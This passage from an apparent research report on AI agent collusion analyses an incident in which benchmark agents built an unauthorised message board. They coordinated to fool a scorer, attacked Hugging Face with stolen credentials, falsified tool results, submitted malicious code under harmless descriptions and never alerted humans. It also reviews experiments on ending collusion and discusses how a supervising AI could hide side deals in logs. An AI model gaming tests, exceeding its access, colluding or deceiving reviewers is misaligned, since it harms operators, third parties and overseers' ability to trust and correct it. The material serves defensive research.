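The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

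Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other. On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. It asked them for help by creating a folder whose name was the message. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, the total was over 70,000 messages and files.

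Greenblatt (2026), Redwood's member of the team, reports that within four hours the agents had a way to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They called an agent "poisoned" if the calculated flag already appeared in its transcript. Hundreds of agents with different tasks therefore had the same aim of finding a general way to fool the scorer.

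The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, as agents hoped to find records there that would reveal how the scorer worked. After one of them found a way in on July 11 and another confirmed it, hundreds abandoned other projects to take part. METR had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the classifications closely.

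| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI's report emphasizes agents that were trying to steal solutions, while METR thinks that most wanted to understand the scorer, since many already believed their tasks had no solution.

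### Agents that did not join

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours. More than 90% of them joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent, but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering.

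No agent alerted a human. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. Drexler argued that collusion is harder among large numbers of agents if a single defector can expose it. Here a single report might have been enough, but nearly all the agents ran on the same model, and OpenAI had not given any of them the job of exposing the others. Drexler would not expect numbers to help much under these conditions.

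Much less is known about the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board. Most of them may not have found it. OpenAI reports that agents given more time to work were more likely to take part. OpenAI chose most of the transcripts it gave METR by searching for contact with the board, so they are little help in judging how an agent that never found it would have behaved.

### Whether the agents made a bargain

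Each agent's objective was to pass its own task, so their objectives were formally different. But one agent passing did not make it harder for the others to pass, and a cheat that worked on every task would have helped them all. In this respect they were like the jointly misaligned components in the first section, which have nothing to negotiate.

Their interests diverged when an experiment put an agent's own run at risk. The agents could observe the scorer only when one of them submitted its work, which ended that agent's run. Each agent controlled its own submission, so the others had to persuade it. Some agents tried to recruit volunteers with little budget left. One agent promised to take down its own target program as an experiment, then tried to delay by two hours. Another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it was already poisoned and had no score to lose, while the result could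 save hundreds of others. The first agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in. Another agent prepared an experiment on the scorer but cancelled it because the risk to its own score seemed too high.

METR found only a few explicit trades. In one, an agent offered to help maintain another agent's altered copy of a test program in return for the same help, and the other agent agreed. Most agents gave away what they learned, and METR noticed no free-riding. This seems to be weak evidence at most against Christiano's argument that act-based agents, which are trained on immediate evaluations, won't sacrifice their own performance to influence a partner. The agents gave up little by sharing information, many of the volunteers believed they had already failed, and an agent working for days towards a single score is not act-based within that period.

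Some agents directed others. About ten hours after the board began, its founder met an agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and gave it its notes. While this successor was active, it sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of the board's total in that period. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with the successor, sometimes through an intermediary. Other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had not appointed any of these agents, so their authority depended on others choosing to comply.

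The agents also developed rules for putting work on hold and vetoing plans, but these rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when nobody replied. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically.

The assignments and promises make this explicit collusion in the report's wider sense, at the expense of OpenAI and Hugging Face. But much of the coordination spread by imitation. For example, two agents independently invented personal inboxes, and a later agent copied the idea after seeing another agent's inbox. Only a quarter of the agents in the table mentioned an assignment or division of labour. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. The 700 attackers were not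 all parties to a negotiated agreement, and the incident provides little evidence of how components would divide a gain they could not all share.

### Training agents to work in teams

OpenAI trains its frontier models to start subagents, delegate work to them and exchange information through an official tool. It believes that models which learned to benefit from working with other agents in this way generalised the behaviour to unauthorised channels. In its training records, OpenAI found rare cases of agents improvising channels when the official tool was switched off. During one training run for an internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

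A simpler explanation for some of this is that OpenAI trained the internal model while an unintended message board was already available. In the first known message on the board, from May 12, an agent asked others to upload a missing file. If agents that used the board scored better, training would have reinforced that behaviour directly, without any generalisation from official teamwork. It is also possible that any capable agent with an impossible task would ask for help if it noticed others nearby.

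An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could train one copy of a model to delegate work and act as a subagent, and train another to do similar tasks alone, with neither having access to improvised channels during training. They could then give both copies impossible tasks and let them discover a message board written by strangers. If the generalisation hypothesis is right, the team-trained copy should post more and follow more of the strangers' assignments, especially when doing so lowers its own score. Similar behaviour from both copies would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. A third copy, trained alone but with accidental access to a message board, would test the simpler explanation.

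Training some copies only as coordinators and others only as subagents would also be useful. A habit of obeying could explain why agents accepted assignments, but not why one of them set up a board. One researcher told METR that training in collaboration might have led agents to treat requests on the board as instructions, but METR did not investigate this.

The internal model made up 95% of the attackers, but this doesn't establish that training for collaboration made it more willing to collude. OpenAI had also trained it for persistence, and the share is hard to interpret without the number of agents running on each model. If the hypothesis is correct, companies can't treat skill at authorised teamwork and willingness to collude as separate properties, because the same training could increase both.

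### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The sellers in the previous section traded in simulated markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied a real one, German petrol stations, for which pricing software became widely available in 2017. Firms rarely disclose what pricing software they use, as the same researchers explain in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (2022), so the team inferred adoption from detailed price data. They looked for structural breaks, which are abrupt and lasting changes in a station's pricing behaviour, such as starting to change prices much more often. Most of the breaks occurred at about the time the software became widely available, which supports the method, although an individual break could have another cause.

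Stations that adopt software may also differ from those that don't. If stations tend to buy it when they expect higher margins, a simple comparison will exaggerate its effect. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters as an *instrument*. They estimated the effect from the part of a station's adoption that its headquarters' decision predicted, which should depend less on local conditions. The estimate is reliable only if that decision affected margins through the software alone. If headquarters changed its other pricing policies at the same time, the estimate would include the effect of those changes too.

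The published study found that adoption raised margins. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) compared stations by the competition they faced.

| Local market | Did margins rise? |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No |
| Two stations, one of which adopts | No |
| Two stations, both of which adopt | Yes |

If the software had only helped stations predict demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. Two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), wrote a summary for competition specialists, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They conclude that adoption may have softened competition.

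This pattern is consistent with tacit collusion, but we can't tell from prices alone how it arose. The programs might have learned to punish price cuts, as in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues. Or they might have matched price cuts so quickly that undercutting no longer attracted customers, which requires no designed or learned punishment. If both stations bought software from the same supplier, its design could have coordinated their prices. In each case, the programs benefited their principals, the station owners, at the expense of drivers, who paid more.

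### Agreements with a supervising AI

Neither case involved a side agreement between a component and a higher-level AI. OpenAI had meant its agents to work alone, and the coordinators among them had no official role. The petrol stations were independent businesses or belonged to brands, and no AI is known to have supervised them. The two cases therefore do not directly test Tirole's model, in which a supervisor accepts something in return for its silence.

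Such an agreement could be very hard to find in logs, because the supervisor's part of the bargain may be to do nothing. In METR's investigation, the transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although some of the attackers ran on the same model. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The AI that summarised the case did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI to review the case, it suggested that the first summary might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. METR found no specific evidence that either AI was deliberately protecting the attacker, but a careless reviewer, a sympathetic one and one that had made a deal could all have written the same summary.

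METR's records covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board, and some agents had communicated elsewhere. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had falsified. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A supervising AI with control over the logs would have more opportunity to alter them than these agents did.

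Even accurate logs help only if someone understands their importance. On June 27, OpenAI's security staff traced suspicious activity to agents using the software store as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. The incident response leaders did not recognise the board's significance at the time. A side agreement made through an authorised channel would look even more ordinary. A company could have people recheck some of the work that a supervising AI has approved. This would reveal faults the AI had failed to report, but not whether it had received anything for overlooking them.

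## Experiments on preventing and ending collusion

People use many measures against collusion in human institutions, such as rechecking a supervisor's work. Idowu and colleagues sort these measures into five classes and propose a version of each for AI agents.

| Class | Example among people | Version for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 | Cut an agent's reward, take away its tools or exclude it |
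| Leniency and whistleblowing | MAN revealed the truck cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion | Reward the first agent to report |
| Monitoring and auditing | Regulators screen electricity bids for suspicious patterns | Log messages and actions, and audit some at random |
| Market design | Buyers use sealed bids, so that a cartel member can undercut the rest unseen | Limit what agents can see and say, or mix different models |
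| Governance | Agencies rotate staff so that inspectors don't grow too close to firms | Rotate agents, deploy in stages and keep a way to shut the system down |

Their own analysis is conceptual, and other researchers have tested some of the five classes more than others. Several experiments have tested sanctions. Enforced rules reduced market division in a simulated market, and Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which Q-learning pricing programs lost reward whenever their price rose above the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. Researchers have tested monitoring with methods including an overseer that read sellers' messages and probes of models' internal states. In market design, they have varied the number of sellers and what each can see. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Foxabbott, Deverett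 and colleagues, reports theoretical and experimental support for three ways of changing a game to reduce collusion between learning agents. Collina and colleagues proved that adding one no-regret seller can lower prices.

Leniency has been tested less. Banerjee (2023) proposed guaranteeing the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but only if the others retaliate. If the sellers believe the guarantee, they compete from the start and the operator never has to pay. The experiments below include a test of rewards for reporting and a test of rotation, done by replacing an agent that has colluded.

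### Collusion that has already formed

Most of the experiments so far began with fresh agents, but an operator will often discover collusion only after it has started. Cahyono studied this case with the peer-verification game, where a message limit keeps agents from sending the complete logs that the rule requires, but they earn more if they accept each other's work anyway. Pairs played until both agents had accepted in two episodes. Cahyono then saved everything the agents remembered and continued each history under different conditions, so differences between conditions can't come from how the collusion began. The experiment used 15 histories from each of three models and had 1,325 runs.

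The table gives the share of episodes in which both agents accepted, over the four or five episodes after each change.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
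| Penalty of 10 points with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One new agent, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One new agent, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Two new agents, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start collusion, but not to sustain it. Most pairs kept colluding even when every episode opened with a notice that rewards had ended. Also deleting the instruction to maximise reward made no difference to GPT-6-Luna, which still colluded in 59% of episodes.

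To check whether the agents were simply repeating themselves, Cahyono took the histories from before the first joint acceptance, when agents had mostly been rejecting, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary. The agents accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts. So they could immediately drop a habit of rejecting when the rule changed, even though they kept ignoring the rule after the reward for doing so was gone.

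### Why the penalty did so little

The 10-point penalty applied to every acceptance made without the complete log, so it lowered the expected reward for accepting from 10p to 10p − 10. Rejecting still earned 10(1 − p), which made it better than accepting by 20(1 − p), or 2.6 points at the earlier value of p = 0.87.

This advantage is hard to notice because the two verdicts earn different amounts only in the rare episodes when the peer's work is wrong. When the work is right, accepting earns 10 − 10 = 0 and rejecting also earns 0. The penalty also lasted for just four episodes. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty that roughly cancels the gain doesn't end collusion quickly. A penalty of 30 points might have worked better.

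The audit message named the violation but left the points unchanged. It greatly reduced collusion by GPT-6-Luna, which colluded less in all 15 histories, but had a much smaller effect on the other two models. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories on database searches instead of code, the message nearly ended collusion (1 episode in 20), as did the notice that rewards had stopped (1 in 25). An explicit explanation can evidently matter more than the points, but operators would have to test this on their own models and tasks.

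### Replacing a colluder

To replace an agent, Cahyono erased its memory and left its partner's intact. With the reward stopped, the new agent never accepted unverified work, so the pair's collusion rate fell to zero. But the remaining colluder still accepted in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. An operator who measured only joint acceptance would conclude that the problem was gone, even though half of the reviews were still unreliable. Telling the GPT-6-Luna colluders that they had a new partner changed nothing.

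When one agent was replaced and the reward stayed in place, collusion returned. The new agent rejected at first, learned from the feedback that its verdict had been wrong, and eventually accepted, as its predecessor had. Its partner was already accepting, so only one agent had to learn to break the rule. Within five episodes, both agents had accepted at least twice in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always ended up colluding, whether or not one agent had colluded before.

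Collusion formed again in 69 of the 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model, though in fewer than half of those that paired GPT-6-Luna with Gemini. Earlier research found that Q-learning pricing programs stop colluding when they meet a new rival, because each has adapted to the partner it trained with. The language models had instead learned to accept a summary as good enough evidence, which they could do with anyone's work.

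### Erasing memory

After stopping the reward without notice, Cahyono also removed all or part of both agents' memory.

| What both agents lost | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Private notes | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given for verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Messages to each other | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

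A complete reset always worked, but no partial reset worked for all three models. DeepSeek's agents could apparently reconstruct the practice from any part of their history that remained. Gemini pairs whose collusion had begun with an explicit agreement still colluded in 96% of episodes after their messages were removed, compared with 22% for pairs whose collusion had begun with an agent privately relaxing the rule. The explicit agreements probably also appeared in other parts of the agents' memory, such as the reasons for their verdicts.

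Another option is to let old memories expire. In a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna, agents that remembered only their last five episodes colluded in 24% of the first five episodes after the reward stopped and in none of the next five. Agents with full memory colluded in 72% of episodes throughout. Collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, although the agents could still remember some unrewarded episodes in which they had colluded.

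These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is in general. Cahyono used only pairs that had colluded within ten rewarded episodes, and pairs that took longer to start colluding might stop more easily. The agents also kept full transcripts of their history, whereas many products store summaries or retrieve selected passages.

### Repairing the channel

In the last intervention, Cahyono removed the cause of the collusion by telling the agents that the message limit no longer applied, so they could send complete logs. He then made one agent's work faulty for three episodes. Its partner, which had colluded before and still remembered doing so, accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with no memory of colluding never accepted it.

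The repair could work immediately because it ended the conflict between the rule and the reward. An agent that reads the complete log can usually tell whether the work is right, so the verdict the rule allows also earns the reward. Replacing an agent leaves the conflict in place, and the new agent receives the same misleading lessons.

The colluders still took faults into account, which also helped. In another pilot, GPT-6-Luna colluders accepted work in only 2 of the 27 cases where their partner had admitted it might be wrong. When an auditor asked whether the complete log had arrived, they told the truth all 60 times, even though their partner lost 10 points as a result.

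The repair test measured whether colluders would catch planted faults over three episodes, not whether they would keep insisting on complete logs. Luo and colleagues found that untrained Qwen agents often accept work without the complete log even when their partner can send it. Making it possible to follow the rule may therefore not be enough for some models.

### Why penalties for bad outcomes have to grow

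Luo and colleagues instead trained agents to follow the rule while the message limit stayed in place. They show why rewarding correct verdicts and penalizing the approval of bad work is an unreliable way to do this.

Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting wrong work. Without the log, the expected rewards are

accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p.

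Accepting pays better if 2p is greater than (1 − p)(2 + λ). Solving for λ, the penalty deters acceptance only if it is above

(4p − 2)/(1 − p).

| Probability that the peer's work is right | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.87 | about 11 |
| 0.95 | 36 |
| 0.99 | 196 |

As agents become more reliable, bad work becomes rarer, so the penalty for accepting it has to grow to outweigh all the times when accepting without checking was correct. The right penalty also changes between tasks and during training. If the designer sets it very high to be safe, a few failures dominate what the model learns.

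A penalty for accepting without evidence doesn't have this problem, because it applies whether or not the work is right. In the original game it would never need to exceed the 10 points at stake in a verdict.

### Training agents to require evidence

The training method of Luo and colleagues, called PROVE, makes the reward depend on whether the complete log arrived.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
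| Complete log, work right | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better for any value of p. Rejecting everything is not the best strategy, however, because a correct verdict on a complete log earns more than a rejection without one. The training procedure uses these scores to adjust the model, but the agents never see them and play with the game's original rewards and feedback.

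The procedure also has to assign credit among an agent's many actions. Suppose four attempts at the same tasks have total scores of −1, −2, −1 and −1, because every attempt includes at least one acceptance without a log. Under the advantage formula from the first section, the three better attempts would each have an advantage of about 0.58. Training would reinforce every action in them, including the acceptances without a log.

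PROVE compares each verdict only with the verdicts at the same point in the other attempts. If the agent accepted in only one of the four attempts at episode 2, that acceptance has an advantage of −1.73 and each of the three rejections has an advantage of 0.58. If it accepted in all four, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that verdict, so the method needs some attempts in which the agent rejects. Because verdicts are scored separately, an agent also gets no training credit for being lenient with its partner in return for a favour later in the run.

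Other actions receive credit according to what they affect:

- A message earns the average score of the two agents' verdicts, because it can supply evidence and also influence what the partner sends back.
- A private note earns the score of the agent's next verdict.
- Each step in solving the agent's own task earns 1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

After four rounds of training, the version with credit for solving tasks colluded in 8.3% of episodes and solved 86.7% of its tasks, compared with 25.0% and 80.8% for a version without it. The same model does the work and the reviewing, so training it only as a reviewer had made it worse at solving tasks.

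### Results of the training

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 runs of six episodes and tested it on ten-episode runs with new tasks.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accept without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Same, when complete logs can be sent | 47.5% | 33.0% |
| Own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

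The improvement lasted beyond the length of the training runs. In episodes seven to ten, untrained pairs colluded 97.5% of the time and trained pairs 2.5%. The improvement also persisted when the game changed. With a reworded rule or a limit of 100 characters per message, trained pairs never colluded, and with a limit of 400 they colluded in 1.7% of episodes. Untrained pairs colluded in 40% to 52% of episodes under the same changes.

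When a trained agent was paired with an untrained partner, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. Collusion requires both agents to accept, so training one agent held the pair's collusion rate to 8.5%, even though its partner was nearly as lenient as before. A company might therefore need to train only one of two reviewers.

The trained agents were told they were wrong more than three times as often as the untrained ones, because they kept rejecting good work. They still sometimes wrote private notes that relaxed the rule, but acted on them only 9% of the time, compared with 72% before training.

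The fall from 65.0% to 1.0% overstates the benefit to a principal. When logs can't arrive, a trained agent rejects almost all work, and most of what it rejects is good. The rule requires this, but a review that approves almost nothing is of little use. When logs could be sent, the published totals imply that the share of verdicts approving wrong work fell only from about 9% to 7.5%. PROVE is likely to be most useful when the channel is also repaired, because the repair makes evidence available and the training makes agents more likely to wait for it.

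### Deposits and rewards for reporting

An operator that can't retrain its agents could instead give them a reason to report each other. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea for *embodied agents*, which control machines such as robots or vehicles. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins the system. The first agent to report a collusive plan before it causes damage receives the other colluders' deposits if a system manager confirms that they behaved as reported. The reporter also puts up a second deposit, which it loses if the manager rejects the report.

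With n colluders, the reporter gains (n − 1)D. Suppose there are M tasks, each worth a net profit of u. In the worst case the colluders take all the tasks, and each earns Mu/n. Liu and colleagues require the reporter's gain to be at least this large, so

D ≥ Mu / (n(n − 1)).

The required deposit is highest for two colluders, when D must be at least Mu/2. The simulation had 1,000 tasks worth 100 each, so this minimum would be 50,000 if the tasks cost nothing to perform. The main test used a deposit of only 1,000.

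A much smaller deposit can work because the formula assumes that a reporter gives up all its other income. A reporter that keeps doing honest work loses only the extra income from collusion. If collusion would raise an agent's income from 7,000 to 7,900, a deposit of 1,000 is enough to make one of two colluders report the other.

In the simulation, between two and five of ten agents colluded, either by reserving tasks for each other or by blocking the other agents' way. Without collusion, the system completed 70.5% of its tasks. Blocking by two agents reduced this to 62.3%, and a valid report restored it. Reserving tasks raised completion slightly, to between 71.7% and 73.5%, so it harmed the excluded agents but not the system's output. Every run in the reporting condition had exactly one valid report, so the researchers seem to have assigned the role of reporter. If so, this comparison doesn't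 test whether an agent would choose to report.

Varying the deposit gives better evidence. With no deposit, all the agents colluded. With the models' randomness at its lowest setting, collusion fell to zero at a deposit of 1,000 among Gemini 3.1 Pro agents and at 2,000 among DeepSeek-V3.2 agents. Removing the reporter's anonymity raised DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 from 63% to 85%. Removing the reward for reporting raised GPT-5.4's rate at a deposit of 500 from 53% to 67%.

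So language models can respond to deposits, at least in a simulation. The unexplained penalty in the peer-verification game may have had a different effect because agents had to infer it from a lower score, whereas the deposit scheme announces its rules in advance. But a rule that names collusion helps only if agents recognise what they are doing as collusion. Idowu and colleagues point out that an agent may have learned a collusive habit without any internal concept of it, and such an agent would have nothing to report. Asking agents specific questions may work better, as it did with the GPT-6-Luna colluders who admitted that no log had arrived.

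The scheme also provides weaker anonymity than it appears to. It uses *ring signatures*, which prove that a member of a group signed a message but don't reveal which member. In a group of ten agents, an outsider has a one in ten chance of guessing the reporter. But if only two agents knew of the plan, the one that didn't report it knows that the other did.

Liu and colleagues also compare their scheme with two defences that detect attacks after they begin. They give their own scheme a perfect score on all eight sets of test questions, apparently because they count every attack as prevented. This makes the comparison poor evidence that the scheme works better.

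### What the operator needs

The measures differ greatly in what they require.

| Measure | What the operator needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with an audit message | A record of what evidence each agent received | A check on every acceptance |
| Replacing an agent | A way to tell which agents colluded | The knowledge of the agent that leaves |
| Erasing memory | Access to everything the agents have stored | All that they have learned about the job |
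| Repairing the cause | Knowledge of the cause and power to change it | In this game, reading logs of up to 24,000 characters |
| Training on evidence | The model's weights and a mechanical check of evidence | Training runs, and good work rejected when evidence can't arrive |
| Deposits and rewards | Lasting identities, a penalty that agents respond to and an honest manager | Verifying reports, including false ones |

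Erasing memory looks like the simplest reliable measure, but in long projects it also destroys useful knowledge. An agent that has spent days on a company's software knows which tests are unreliable and which fixes have failed, and it loses this knowledge in a full reset. A reset also has to be repeated for as long as the reward continues. Fresh DeepSeek pairs always colluded again within four episodes, so an operator would have to erase their memory every few episodes. If the operator saves a copy of the history before each reset, it can still investigate what happened.

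Sanctions and deposits depend on agents having lasting identities, but Idowu and colleagues note that a developer can copy an agent, change it slightly and relaunch it with a clean record. Harsh sanctions can also discourage useful cooperation, and some measures interfere with each other. For example, an operator that restricts messages to stop agents from colluding may also stop them from reporting collusion.

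### Unknown causes and corruptible managers

The researchers knew what caused collusion in the peer-verification game because they had built the cause in, whereas an operator would first have to find it. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, removing the impossible tasks might have prevented much of the coordination, but no experiment has separated the effect of those tasks from the effects of other possible causes.

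PROVE also depends on a computer being able to check whether the complete log arrived. A company could use a similar rule for code that must pass certain tests before approval, but it would be much harder to use one for a judgement such as whether a design is sound. The check must also be beyond the agents' control, since some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified tool results in their own transcripts. Luo and colleagues suggest cryptographically signed tool outputs, or logs that agents can add to but not alter.

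None of these experiments includes a higher-level AI that could join the collusion. Liu and colleagues assume that the manager is honest, because a dishonest one could damage the system without the agents' help. But in their design, a self-interested manager would have a reason to reject valid reports, because it receives the reporter's deposit if it rejects a report, while the colluders' deposits go to the reporter if it confirms one.

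Suppose two agents who have each deposited 1,000 collude, and one reports the other. The manager gains 1,000 by rejecting the report, and the accused agent would pay the manager up to another 1,000 to reject it. If the manager values such payments in full, Tirole's reasoning implies that the company must offer the manager at least 2,000 to confirm the report. If forfeited deposits did not go to the manager, this minimum would fall to 1,000.
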